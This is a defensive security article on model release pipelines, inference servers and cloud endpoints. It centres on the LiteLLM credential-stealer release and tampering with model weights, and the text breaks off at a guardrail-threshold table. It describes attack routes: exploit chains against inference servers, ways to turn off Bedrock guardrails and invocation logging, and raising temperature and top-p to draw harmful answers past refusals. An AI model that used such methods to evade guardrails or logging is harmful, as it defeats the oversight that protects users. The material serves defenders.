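| PyPI | 11:39 to 13:23 | 1 hour 44 minutes | Anyone who installed LiteLLM without pinning an older version |
| Docker Hub and GitHub's container registry | 11:46 to 14:20 | 2 hours 34 minutes | Anyone who fetched `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` or `main-stable` |

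The tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` can be moved from one image to another. According to LiteLLM's notes for an earlier release, `latest` and `main-stable` move to each new stable image. A cautious customer who had chosen `main-stable` could therefore receive the malware without changing any settings. By default, Kubernetes checks for a new image every time it starts a container with the tag `latest`. A company that started such containers at six random times that day had a 49% chance of fetching the malicious image at least once.

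Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the Python package. That is nearly eight a second, but one pipeline can download a package many times. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use.

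Gateways were especially valuable targets. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) notes that the malware took model providers' keys from the gateway's database, as well as cloud credentials and saved browser passwords. As in March, a `.pth` file started the malware whenever a Python program ran. Affected users had to delete the malicious files before reinstalling LiteLLM, because pip, Python's installer, is a Python program and would have started the malware again.

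A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06. LiteLLM learned of the malicious release shortly before 13:00 (6 a.m. in California), and PyPI blocked the package at 13:23. The Docker images stayed up for another 57 minutes while LiteLLM woke the people who had access to the registry. Publishing a release should require two people, but a single person should be able to withdraw it, and someone who can do so should always be on call. An intruder could abuse that power to remove good releases, but this would do less damage than publishing malware.

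### Why the second approval added so little

LiteLLM's security controls weren't independent, because the owner's token gave the attacker a way to reach or remove all the others. LiteLLM's early report had said that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls".

If two engineers must approve a release and each has a 5% chance of having a token stolen in a given year, the chance of both tokens being stolen is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, provided the thefts are independent. If the pipeline stores both tokens, an intruder in the pipeline gets both, so the chance is that of a pipeline break-in. Approvers' personal tokens therefore shouldn't be stored in a pipeline or any other shared system.

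The usual way to enforce approval on GitHub is branch protection, a set of conditions, such as a review or a passing test, that a change must meet before it can enter an important branch. ConSol, a consultancy, recommends two settings. One cancels existing approvals when somebody adds new commits, so an attacker can't get a harmless change approved and then alter it. The other requires approval from someone other than the last person to add a commit. Without it, an attacker could add malicious code to a colleague's proposal and approve it from the same account.

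An attacker with several stolen accounts can satisfy both settings. LiteLLM's release repository was better protected because it accepted approvals only from a short list of people, but the owner could turn the whole arrangement off.

### Why the repairs after March didn't stop the attack

Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists the changes the company made to its pipeline after March. Those changes addressed the earlier attack, in which attackers stole permanent publishing credentials and bypassed the pipeline. In October, the attacker took control of the pipeline instead.

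| Change after March | What it makes harder | Why it didn't stop version 1.107.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tests and security scans | Stealing publishing credentials through a compromised scanner | The attacker already had the owner's token |
| A separate repository for releases | Reaching release credentials from a test job | The same owner controlled both repositories |
| Trusted Publishing on PyPI | Uploading a package with a stolen password | The authorised release job uploaded the package |
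| Version tags that nobody can move | Replacing an image after its release | The attacker published a new version |
| Signed container images | Passing off an image built elsewhere as LiteLLM's | LiteLLM's pipeline signed the malicious image |

Trusted Publishing can also help outsiders spot an attack. GitHub notes that security researchers investigate when a package suddenly stops using it, since an attacker may have uploaded the new version with stolen credentials. There would have been no such warning in October, because the upload came from the usual pipeline.

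### What the signature proved

LiteLLM had signed its images with one stored key. Its *Verify Docker Image Signature* gave customers a command to check an image's signature against the matching public key. The malicious images would pass because the pipeline had signed them, and the check doesn't cover where the pipeline got its source code.

Customers could fetch the public key by commit hash or, more conveniently, by release tag. LiteLLM warned that the tag was only as reliable as the repository's tag protection. An intruder with an owner's token can turn off that protection, so the commit hash is safer.

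LiteLLM replaced the signing key on 23 October and has since moved to keyless signing, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. This Sigstore method uses a new key each time, so an intruder has no permanent key to copy. Customers should also remove the old key from their checks, in case the attacker has a copy. But keyless signing wouldn't have stopped version 1.107.0, because the genuine release job would have obtained a genuine certificate.

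### Whether provenance would have revealed the lookalike

LiteLLM's release repository contains the job that builds and publishes the software, and a separate source repository contains the code. The attacker changed which source repository the job used.

GitHub's standard provenance tool takes the repository name and commit from the running workflow's identity token. For version 1.107.0, a provenance record from this tool would have listed LiteLLM's genuine release repository but not `Berri-AI/litellm`. A customer who checked only that the release came from LiteLLM's official workflow would have accepted the release.

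SLSA, a widely used standard for provenance, has a field for listing everything a build fetched, but it doesn't require the list to be complete. If the release job fills in the list, an attacker who can edit the job can make it record the genuine name regardless of what it downloaded. To prevent this, the build service would have to record the downloads itself, outside the job's control.

To catch the October release reliably, a verifier would have had to check that:

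- the package's digest matched the one in the provenance record, and the expected build service had signed that record;
- the release job came from a commit that LiteLLM's authorised reviewers had approved;
- the source code came from `BerriAI/litellm`, using an exact comparison or GitHub's permanent numerical identifier for the repository;
- the source commit belonged to the protected main branch.

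Even GitHub's standard record might have been enough if the verifier had checked the release job's commit, because the attacker's edit created a new one. But the verifier would have needed a separate list of approved commits, because the attacker had disabled the review rules on GitHub.

An attacker with an owner's token could also have put the malware in the genuine source repository, and every name in the record would then have been correct. But the malware would have been in public view, where developers and automated scanners might have noticed it.

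### An approval that the owner can't remove

The best protection against the theft of an owner's token is an approval rule stored outside the owner's control. Ose and Steindler (2026) describe one example, the staged publishing feature of npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. It requires a further approval, with two-factor authentication, before a new version becomes available. An intruder who controls a project's GitHub organisation still needs that approval on npm to release a new version.

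The support company can do this more easily than an open-source project because it controls both the pipeline and the servers that use the model. It can require both a person and the pipeline to sign version 2's digest, and keep the list of accepted approvers in a separate cloud account. The head of security manages that account and has no administrator rights on GitHub. An attacker would then have to compromise two administrators. This protection fails if the GitHub owner can also log in to the cloud account, or if the pipeline holds a credential that can edit the list.

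Approvers should sign each release with a hardware security key, a small device that stores its secret internally and works only when somebody touches it. A stolen token then isn't enough to approve a release. Using the device only to log in wouldn't have helped LiteLLM, because the attacker stole tokens that GitHub had issued after login.

A touch on the signing device shows that somebody was present, but malware on the approver's laptop could display one digest and send another to the device. Before the model goes live, the approver should use a different machine to check that the published digest matches the one in the test record. The approval request must also show the source repository, its commit and any edits to the release job. An honest approver who saw only "version 1.107.0" would have had no reason to suspect that a repository's name contained an extra hyphen.

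### Giving the agent a smaller token

The Agent Platform only had to propose code changes, so it didn't need an owner's token. It could have used a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, with permission to open pull requests in a few named repositories. The attacker would then have gained little more than that permission.

A service account can still have too much power. Boost Security found that the Aqua account TeamPCP used against Trivy in March was a service account, and it could publish releases. The agent's account also shouldn't be able to edit workflow files, because LiteLLM's attacker obtained the engineers' tokens by editing them. Jobs on the agent's branches should have no access to secrets, for the same reason that jobs testing outsiders' pull requests shouldn't.

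GitHub's workflow execution policies, introduced in 2026, let organisations restrict who can start workflows and which events can trigger them. They are useful against an attacker with a token stolen from an engineer or agent, but an owner who can edit the policy can get around it.

Putting releases in a separate repository helps for the same limited reason. It forced LiteLLM's attacker to use the owner's token openly. A stronger setup would put the release repository in a separate GitHub organisation, with a different owner whose token is never given to a program. This adds another set of accounts to maintain, and somebody has to be able to recover them if the owner leaves.

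### Alerts, delays and expiry dates

The attacker began overriding LiteLLM's branch protection 91 minutes before the malicious package appeared. An alert could have prevented the release, but only if someone had been awake to act on it at 3:08 a.m. California time. An automatic delay is more dependable. If any change to the release rules blocks publication for 24 hours, the on-call engineer has time to investigate.

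GitHub should send its audit log to a system that the GitHub owner can't edit, and the delay has to operate outside GitHub too. Otherwise an intruder could remove both. The company should also set up alerts for deleted workflow runs. LiteLLM's attacker deleted two on 10 October, so an alert could have prompted an investigation 11 days before the release.

Expiry dates would have helped most with the forgotten master key. If it had expired within 90 days of the leak, it would have stopped working by 25 August, well before the attacker used it. Heaton (2026), in *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys*, reports a similar problem at Zeabur, a deployment platform. Its administrators' tokens never expired, and Zeabur overlooked them when it replaced credentials after a breach in August. In October an attacker used leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million customer settings at Zeabur.

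An exception to the release rules should cover one named release, identified by its digest, and end when the company publishes that release. An expiry date is less useful because LiteLLM had relaxed its office-device rule only in the week of the attack, so even a seven-day limit might have left the exception in force. If the usual approval device is unavailable, the exception should name a substitute of similar strength.

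### Releasing quickly without weakening approval

A strict approval rule that depends on one device in an office will often delay security fixes that customers need urgently, because an office staffed 40 hours a week is open only 24% of the week. LiteLLM's decision to relax its rule was understandable. But the delay comes from having one device in one place, and the company could instead have given hardware keys to several approvers in different locations.

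More frequent releases also require more approvals, and people who approve several releases a day may stop reading the changes. But a small release is easier to review than a month's worth of changes. The pipeline can help by showing only what has changed since the last approved release, with edits to the release job at the top.

After an audit by the security company Trail of Bits, LiteLLM planned to publish a series of fixes over three to four weeks. It will send fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities to a private registry first, so that customers can install them before attackers can study the public patch. Customers with access to the registry will have more time to check an urgent update.

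The support company replaces its model only every few months, so waiting a day for approval does little harm. A fix for its gateway may be more urgent. The company has only two engineers, and a release could be held up if one of them is on holiday, so it makes the head of security a third approver and gives each of the three a hardware key.

| Action | Who must agree | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Publish version 2 | One person to propose it and a different one to sign its digest | None after the tests |
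| Publish an urgent security fix | Two people, as for version 2 | None; the company may shorten the tests |
| Withdraw a release | Anyone on call | None |
| Change the release rules | The head of security and one engineer | 24 hours, with an alert to all three approvers |
| Add or replace an approver | The head of security and one engineer | 24 hours, with an alert to all three approvers |
| Make an exception for one release | Two approvers, with a written reason | None; it ends with that release |

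In an emergency, the company can skip some tests of answer quality, but it still requires the second approval, which takes minutes if an approver is on call. If an engineer asked the AI agent to propose the release, the other engineer or the head of security has to approve it, because otherwise one person could control both the proposal and the approval.

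## Loading the new model onto the inference server

The approved package for version 2 is now in the support company's registry, and the inference server has to load it. An attacker who can make the server load a different model, or change the weights after they load, can serve customers an untested model without tampering with the registry or the pipeline.

### Four ways to give a server new weights

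The simplest way to load a new model is to restart the server. The operator changes the version in the server's settings, and the server reads the new files from storage when it starts again. Customers needn't notice the restart if a second server handles their requests in the meantime.

Three other methods avoid the restart. The server can load and unload whole models on request through a management interface. A live update overwrites the weights in memory, which is useful mainly in reinforcement learning, where training changes the model every few minutes. The third method adds a LoRA adapter to a model that is already loaded.

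| Server | Calls that change the model | Who can use them by default | What a caller can replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton | Load and unload | Nobody; after the operator turns on "explicit" mode, anyone who can reach the server | A whole model, including its code |
| SGLang | Update weights from disk or over the network | Any program on the same machine | All the weights, if the new model has the same architecture and size |
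| vLLM | Load and unload an adapter | Nobody, until the operator sets an environment variable | The adapter behind a name |
| Ollama | Pull, create, copy and delete | Any program on the same machine | The weights, chat template or system prompt behind a name |

Operators usually open SGLang and Ollama to the network so that other machines can use the model. This also exposes the management calls, which use the same port as customers' questions. Defaults can change between releases, so an engineer should check them for the release the company runs.

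Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, normally loads every model in its storage folder at start-up and refuses later requests to load others. In explicit mode it accepts them, and a request can include the model's configuration and files. An attacker who can send such a request doesn't need access to storage, and a digest check on the stored files won't detect the change. Triton also accepts models written as Python programs, so anyone who can load a model can run code. Its documentation recommends a proxy that handles authentication. Triton can also require a secret header for load calls, but HTTP and gRPC have separate settings, and an operator who protects only HTTP leaves gRPC open.

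Triton's third mode, polling, checks the folder regularly and loads whatever has changed. The maintainers advise against it in production because the server may read a half-finished change. Polling also lets anyone who can write to the folder replace the model.

In SGLang, a caller names a folder and the server replaces its weights with the ones there. The new weights must match the model's architecture, but this is little protection because an attacker can fine-tune a copy of version 2, which will fit exactly. SGLang has a separate administrator key for these calls. If the operator sets only the ordinary API key, that key also works for weight updates, so anyone who steals it from the support application can replace the model.

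vLLM has a similar weakness once run-time adapter loading is on, because the application's key also covers the adapter calls. A caller can load a new adapter under a name that applications already use, and they will receive its answers without any change to their settings. The maintainers warn that the feature is only for isolated environments where every user is trusted. They also say not to enable vLLM's development mode in production. It adds powerful control calls, and the API key protects only addresses that begin with `/v1`.

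Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine, requires no password for its local interface. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack points out that anyone who reaches this interface can delete models, fill the disk by pulling new ones, or create a model with their own system prompt. If the new model takes the old one's name, applications that request the old model will use the new one instead.

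The support company changes models too rarely to need any of these calls, so it should leave them off and load version 2 by restarting the inference server.

### From a faulty request to a replaced model

Turning off the management calls doesn't help if an ordinary request can take over the server. In August 2025, researchers at Wiz described how a chain of flaws in Triton made this possible:

1. The attacker sends an oversized request to a model that uses Triton's Python component. The error message reveals the name of a block of memory that the component uses internally.
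2. Triton lets clients register shared memory, so that they can pass large inputs without copying them. The attacker registers the internal block by name, and Triton doesn't check who owns it.
3. The attacker can now read and write that memory through normal-looking requests. By corrupting the data there, the attacker gets the server to run code.

An attacker who can run code inside the server has the server's own access to the model, without needing a password or the load call. The code can copy the weights, alter the answers, or, if the server has write access to its storage, replace the files.

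These are some of the main flaws of 2025 and 2026 in the four servers:

| Server | CVE number | What an attacker could do | Affected versions | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triton | CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320, CVE-2025-23334 | Run code through the chain above | Before 25.07 | 25.07 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-32444 | Run code by sending a pickle to the Mooncake add-on, which links several servers | 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 | 0.8.5 |
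| vLLM | CVE-2025-62164 | Crash the server, and possibly run code, with malformed prompt data | 0.10.2 to 0.11.0 | 0.11.1 |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-22778 | Run code with a malicious video, if the model accepts video | 0.8.3 to 0.14.0 | 0.14.1 |
| Ollama | CVE-2026-7482 | Read the server's memory by creating a model from a malformed file | Before 0.17.1 | 0.17.1 |

A company that updated vLLM to 0.11.1 because of the earlier `auto_map` flaw, and has not updated it since, would still have the video flaw. If version 2 handles only text, the company can reasonably treat the video flaw as less urgent, but it should check whether the server accepts video anyway.

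The Ollama flaw lets an attacker use management calls to steal customers' messages. The attacker's file is shorter than its stated length, so Ollama reads past the end of it while converting the model and saves whatever it finds as weights. This data can include API keys and other users' conversations. The attacker then uses another management call to upload the converted model to their own server.

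SGLang's weight-update call had a flaw too. In version 0.4.6 it unpickled data from the caller (CVE-2025-10164), so a caller could run code without preparing a working model. Two other SGLang components, for generating media and for splitting work between machines, unpickled network messages from anyone who could reach them (CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060). Similar mistakes recur because projects borrow each other's code. In 2025 the security company Oligo traced one unsafe way of exchanging messages through vLLM, SGLang, and software from Meta and NVIDIA. When one server gets such a fix, users of the others should check whether theirs needs it.

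A malicious model file can also exploit flaws in the software that reads it, even if the file's format holds no executable code. Ventuzelo (2025) notes in *Breaking AI Inference Systems* that errors in how Ollama parses GGUF or safetensors files can lead to remote code execution. The hacking contest Pwn2Own included Ollama and Triton in its first AI category, in Berlin in 2025.

Keeping a server on its local address is a sensible precaution, but web pages can sometimes get around it through DNS rebinding. The attacker's page loads normally, and then the attacker points the site's domain name at an internal address. The browser still treats that address as part of the same site, so the page can send it requests. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that researchers used this method against NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for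 running AI agents, to reach Ollama and persistently change the model's behaviour. NVIDIA has patched the flaw, CVE-2026-65105. A server should therefore require a password for management calls, even those from its own machine.

In 2023 Oligo found that TorchServe's management interface by default accepted calls from the network without a password and would fetch a model from any web address the caller supplied. TorchServe is no longer actively maintained, so a company still using it should plan to replace it.

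### What a count of exposed servers shows

In September, Paganini (2026) reported in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that researchers at Mysterium VPN had found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the internet. Only 2% of them, or about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which normally makes a server refuse requests without credentials. Underhill (2026) reported in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* that the number of exposed AI tools had risen by more than 60% in nine months.

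The 98% figure may overstate how many of these endpoints let a stranger replace a model, because some products show their login page to everyone and check the password inside the application. A test for an HTTP gate can miss that check. The figure also counts endpoints, and one organisation may own many of them.

An exposed server may hold no model. Tailscale, which sells private networking, cites an earlier scan in which Cisco's Talos team found just over 1,100 Ollama servers. About 20% had models available. The rest were still open to manipulation, including uploads of untrusted models.

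*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated badly configured LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama servers. In four weeks they received 426,832 requests, or nearly 1,100 per decoy per day. About three-quarters of the requests only sought information such as the version or the list of models, and only about 6% of the addresses ever asked a model to generate anything. Most visitors were apparently still looking for targets. But the first malicious request came within five hours, so if an engineer opens a port for an evening to finish an upgrade, strangers may well find it that same night.

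A scan of 10 November comes closer to showing tampering. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* reports that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 exposed Ollama servers. Of these, 4,209 (54.8%) had model names that Rapid7 interpreted as signs of unauthorised activity. A strange name is indirect evidence, since the owner might have chosen it, but an owner can find out by comparing the server's list of models with the approved one.

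A gateway can also require a key and still be insecure. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that 294 of 3,074 gateways accepted "sk-1234", an example administrator key. A scanner that checked only whether a gateway required a key would have counted those 294 as protected.

### Changing the weights after the check

Even if the server loads exactly the approved files, other software and hardware may be able to change the weights once they are in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU). On 29 October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published research on this problem, conducted with NVIDIA. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's description of an "integrity gap" between the files that passed verification and the model that is answering.

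*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two demonstrations by Eclypsium. In one, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, an altered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute, and users had no sign of it. Eclypsium used NVIDIA's platform but considers other hardware vulnerable too. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strongly protecting memory access blocks this route of attack.

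Both views can be right, because the attacker must already control something that can write to the model's memory, such as the operating system, a driver or a device's firmware (the software built into hardware). *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) identifies the host machine as the easiest target. An outsider who can only send questions to the support assistant doesn't have this control, but exploiting one of the server flaws above would bring them much closer to it.

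An attacker can sometimes change the weights in memory without controlling the hardware. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) did this in a laboratory with a malicious Python library that the inference program had imported. The library used Rank-One Model Editing, a published technique that changes a model's output about a chosen subject by making a small change to one layer. When asked the same question after the edit, the model gave a false answer, though its file on disk was unchanged. The edit opened no files and looked like ordinary GPU work to the host. Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells a tool for detecting such edits, and they used a small model they had set up themselves. But malware like that in the two LiteLLM releases, which started with every Python program, would have been well placed to do the same.

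Physical effects in memory chips can change weights as well. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes this attack on an NVIDIA RTX A6000. Osborne (2026) reports in *AI's hidden attack surface* that a single flipped bit cut one model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. One bit can have such a large effect because computers store a weight as a fraction and an exponent. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent can turn 0.5 into 32,768.

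Such a collapse is sabotage, and the company would notice it quickly. But Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that two teams used flipped bits in GPU memory to take over the host machine in 2026. The attack works only if the IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can reach, is off. BIOS settings leave it off by default, so the company should turn it on. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits but somewhat reduces speed. The company should also avoid sharing a GPU with strangers, because the attacker has to run code on it.

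Attackers can also get in through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators control a server remotely. NVIDIA examined one firmware package for these controllers, common in data centres, and found 18 vulnerabilities. Reinstalling the server's operating system doesn't remove an intruder from the controller.

A digest check at load time can't detect any of these changes, and repeating it on the stored files won't help because the files are still correct. Hashing the weights in memory is difficult because servers often rearrange weights as they load them. The hash then won't match the file's digest, so the company would need a reference value from a trusted machine with the same set-up. A compromised operating system could also report the expected value regardless of what was in memory.

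Restarting from verified files removes an edit that existed only in memory, but the edit will return if the malware that made it is still there. The company can also ask the running model a fixed set of questions and compare its decisions with the test record. This would catch a damaged model but could miss a narrow edit, just as it could miss a hidden trigger.

Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a record of the firmware and software that started, gives better evidence about the host. The record covers only startup, so an attacker who exploits a flaw later may leave it unchanged. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a proposal by the company OPAQUE to release weights only to machines that pass such a check. The proposal's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, so the support company shouldn't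 rely on it yet.

### A procedure for loading version 2

For a company of this size, stolen credentials and unpatched servers are more likely than tampered firmware, so it should address those first.

1. The company patches the inference server, drivers and firmware before version 2 goes in. It runs version 1 on the patched server for a few days, so that a fault in the new software doesn't look like a fault in the new model. The release tests for version 2 must have used this same server release.

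2. An engineer prepares a second server for version 2 while the first keeps answering customers. The engineer leaves explicit loading, live weight updates, run-time adapters and development mode off, and turns the IOMMU on.

3. A proxy stands between the gateway and this server. It requires a key and passes on only the one or two addresses needed to answer questions. A list of forbidden addresses would be weaker, because a new release may add a management call that nobody has put on the list.

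4. Administrators reach the server, and its baseboard management controller, through a separate network that applications and office computers can't use. They log in with personal accounts and a second factor. Messages between inference machines also stay on a private network, since several of the flaws above were in software that trusted those messages.

5. The server can read the stored model but can't write to the storage, and its cloud permissions cover nothing else there. A takeover of the server then can't replace the copy that other servers will load.

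6. A small start-up program copies the files to a private folder, computes their digests and compares them with the list that the approvers signed. It covers the configuration, chat template and any adapter as well as the weights, and it refuses to continue if a file is missing, changed or extra. The server then loads those private copies. If it went back to shared storage after the check, an attacker could swap a file in between.

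7. From the application's network, an engineer tries to list, load and delete models, and confirms that every attempt fails. The engineer also repeats the fixed questions from the release tests.

The start-up program has to run every time a server starts, including when a crashed server restarts at night or heavy traffic requires an extra one. Hashing 40 gigabytes takes about 40 seconds at one gigabyte per second, and an operator under pressure may want to skip it, so the program should have no option to skip hashing. It should get the public keys for checking the approvers' signatures from the separate account that the head of security manages, not from the storage that holds the model.

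## Changing the settings of a live endpoint

The inference server is now running the approved version 2, and every digest matches. An intruder who can't alter the weights can still change the endpoint's settings to collect customers' messages or make the assistant misbehave. On a cloud platform, this may take only two API calls, and customers see no interruption.

### How a SageMaker endpoint can copy its traffic

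Suppose the support company ran version 2 on SageMaker, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) model-hosting platform, instead of on its own server. SageMaker keeps an endpoint's settings in a record called an endpoint configuration. The `CreateEndpointConfig` call creates a new configuration, and `UpdateEndpoint` switches a live endpoint to it. SageMaker then starts new machines, moves the traffic to them and deletes the old ones, according to AWS's *UpdateEndpoint* documentation. The endpoint keeps its name, so the support application keeps working without changes.

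The settings in AWS's *CreateEndpointConfig* include several that could expose customers' data:

- Data capture saves requests, answers or both to a storage location named in the configuration.
- A shadow variant is a second model that receives a copy of the production traffic.
- A core-dump setting names a storage location for the memory of a crashed model process, which may contain customers' messages.
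- `EnableSSMAccess` opens the machines to remote login.
- Network isolation stops the model's containers from making or receiving network calls. A new configuration can leave it off.

Companies use data capture to monitor the quality of a model's answers. AWS's *Capture data from real-time endpoint* explains that the customer can sample up to 100% of requests and that the files reach storage within a couple of minutes. SageMaker's monitoring product, Model Monitor, closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, but capture works without it, so a company that has never used Model Monitor is still exposed.

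The captured files contain customers' actual words. NVIDIA's *Replay SageMaker Data Capture Traces* describes a testing tool that reads these files and resends the exact prompts with their original timing. Even if only 20% of requests are captured, the default in Amazon's Python tools, an intruder has an 89% chance of catching at least one request from a ten-message conversation. Chat applications usually resend the earlier messages with each new one, so one late request can contain nearly the whole conversation.

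A shadow variant is harder for users to notice, because AWS returns only the production model's answers to the application. The intruder's model doesn't have to answer well, or at all. If its container has network access, it can send out the requests it receives.

An intruder who has only the `UpdateEndpoint` permission must find an existing configuration to switch to, such as an engineer's forgotten test configuration with capture on and isolation off. Deleting old configurations removes that option, though the company must keep the one needed to return to version 1. The permission may be common among data scientists, since it is included in AWS's *SageMakerStudioProjectRoleMachineLearningPolicy*, a ready-made set of permissions for machine-learning projects.

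### What a SageMaker policy can block

AWS lets a company attach conditions to a permission, such as allowing an engineer to create configurations only for certain models. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon SageMaker* lists the conditions available for each call, but some of the dangerous settings have none.

| Setting in a new configuration | Condition that can restrict it | Other protection |
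|---|---|---|
| The model | `sagemaker:ModelArn` | A test that the condition also stops an unapproved shadow variant |
| Network isolation | `sagemaker:NetworkIsolation` | None needed if the policy requires isolation |
| Capture destination | None | Let the endpoint's cloud role write only to one approved location |
| Core-dump destination | None | The same limit on the role |
| Remote login | None | Give nobody permission to open a session on these machines |

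AWS offers a condition on the storage location of feature groups, another SageMaker component, so it could presumably add one for data capture. Until then, the limit on the endpoint's role is the best substitute. An intruder could try to attach a more powerful role to the new configuration, but that also requires the `iam:PassRole` permission, which few people need.

`UpdateEndpoint` accepts conditions only on tags, the labels that customers put on their cloud resources. The company can allow an endpoint to switch only to configurations tagged "approved", and allow only its release role to apply that tag. The second rule has to cover tags added during a configuration's creation as well as later, or an intruder could tag their own configuration as approved.

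### Guardrails and logs on Bedrock

The support company has no weights to protect if the hosted model behind its gateway runs on Bedrock, AWS's service for models from several developers. But it does control the model's guardrails and the log of prompts and answers.

In an article for The Hacker News (2026), the security company XM Cyber reports eight ways to attack a Bedrock environment, each starting from a low-level permission. They include weakening guardrails, tampering with logs and altering stored prompts. XM Cyber sells software that looks for such routes, but *Novel Bedrock Attack Techniques* (Parizer and Peleg, 2026), a conference talk from the security company Varonis, also covered ways to abuse the guardrails.

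Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened* (2026), an alert rule for security teams, monitors four calls. `DeleteGuardrail` and `UpdateGuardrail` affect a single guardrail, while `DeleteEnforcedGuardrailConfiguration` and `PutEnforcedGuardrailConfiguration` affect the one an organisation imposes centrally. An update is more dangerous than a deletion in one respect, because a check that a guardrail exists will still pass after an intruder has removed half of its forbidden topics.

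Bedrock lets customers save numbered versions of a guardrail, and later edits don't change them. Every edit takes effect immediately if the gateway requests the working draft. If it requests a saved version instead, an intruder has to change the gateway's settings as well as the guardrail.

The log needs protection because security alerts can depend on it and because it contains customers' conversations. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* explains that all of the company's alerts on suspicious prompts and answers depend on the log, so an intruder can stop them with one call that turns off logging. Another call can redirect the log to the intruder's own storage, which also gives the intruder the conversations. An intruder who only wants the conversations may be able to read them where the log is already stored.

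Bedrock logs model interactions only if the customer has turned logging on, although XM Cyber writes that it "logs every model interaction". In November 2025 Sysdig watched an intruder gain full administrator rights in an AWS account in under ten minutes, starting from credentials left in public storage. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the intruder confirmed that Bedrock's logging was off and then used several models at the victim's expense. Leaving the log off may protect customers' privacy, but it also helps intruders like this one. It is better to keep the log on, store it in a separate cloud account and delete old entries after a few weeks.

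The support company should allow the gateway's key to call only one model. Bedrock API keys are meant for sending requests to models, but a key whose owner has wider permissions can also delete guardrails or turn off logging. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock API Key Used for Destructive or Anti-Recovery Action* notes that CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, marks every call made with a Bedrock API key, so the company can also set an alert for any call other than a request to that model.

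### Azure and Vertex AI

Public research on Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning and Google's Vertex AI has concentrated on theft. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson describe attacks on both platforms that begin with stolen credentials. In their Azure example, the attacker uses a phishing message to persuade a data scientist to approve a login the attacker started, and receives an access token. In the Vertex AI example, the attacker takes a token from an engineer's computer, exports a model to cloud storage and downloads it.

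Hawkins and Thompson didn't test changes to live endpoints, but the same tokens could probably make some of them. Azure can mirror part of an endpoint's traffic to a second deployment, and Vertex AI can log requests and responses to a database table. They found few public rules for detecting misuse of these platforms, so a company that moves from AWS to either one may have to write its own alerts.

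### Settings that change the answers

Other settings leave the traffic alone and change what the model writes. One is the temperature, which controls how much chance affects each word. At every step the model gives each possible next word a score s, and the server turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a word = exp(s ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(s ÷ T) over all possible words

where T is the temperature. Suppose that a harmful request leaves the model with only two possible first words, one that begins a refusal (99%) and one that begins a harmful answer (1%), at a temperature of 1. Doubling the temperature replaces the ratio between them, 99 to 1, with its square root, about 10 to 1. The harmful beginning now has a probability of 9.1%. Over ten attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once rises from 10% to 62%.

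This risk also depends on a second setting, top-p. With top-p at 0.95, the server keeps only the most likely words, stopping once their combined probability reaches 95%. At a temperature of 1, the refusal reaches 95% alone, so the server discards the harmful word. At a temperature of 2, the refusal has only 90.9%, so the server keeps the harmful word if it applies the temperature before top-p. An engineer who tests each setting separately could miss a risk that depends on both.

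In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Huang and colleagues showed that this weakness was serious in the open models of the time. They raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to more than 95% across 11 models, including Llama 2, by changing only how the software chose words. They tried dozens of settings for each request and picked the most harmful answer, so the figure reflects what a persistent attacker could achieve and overstates the effect of any single change. It is also weak evidence about a model released in 2026, which may refuse far more firmly, but the arithmetic still applies. In the two-word example, a harmful beginning with a probability of one in a million at a temperature of 1 would have a probability of one in a thousand at a temperature of 2.

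Real answers are less simple because a model can begin badly and still refuse a few words later, so the support company has to measure the effect by repeating its release tests at the highest temperature and top-p that the endpoint accepts. The gateway should then reject requests outside the tested range. The upgrade can also change the sampling settings by itself, because vLLM by default reads recommended values from a file that comes with the model.

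Guardrail thresholds present a different problem, because a harmful change can look like an improvement. Many guardrails give each message a score and block it if the score exceeds a limit. Suppose that the support assistant receives 10,000 ordinary messages and 20 hostile ones a day:

| | Original limit | Looser limit |
|---|---|---|
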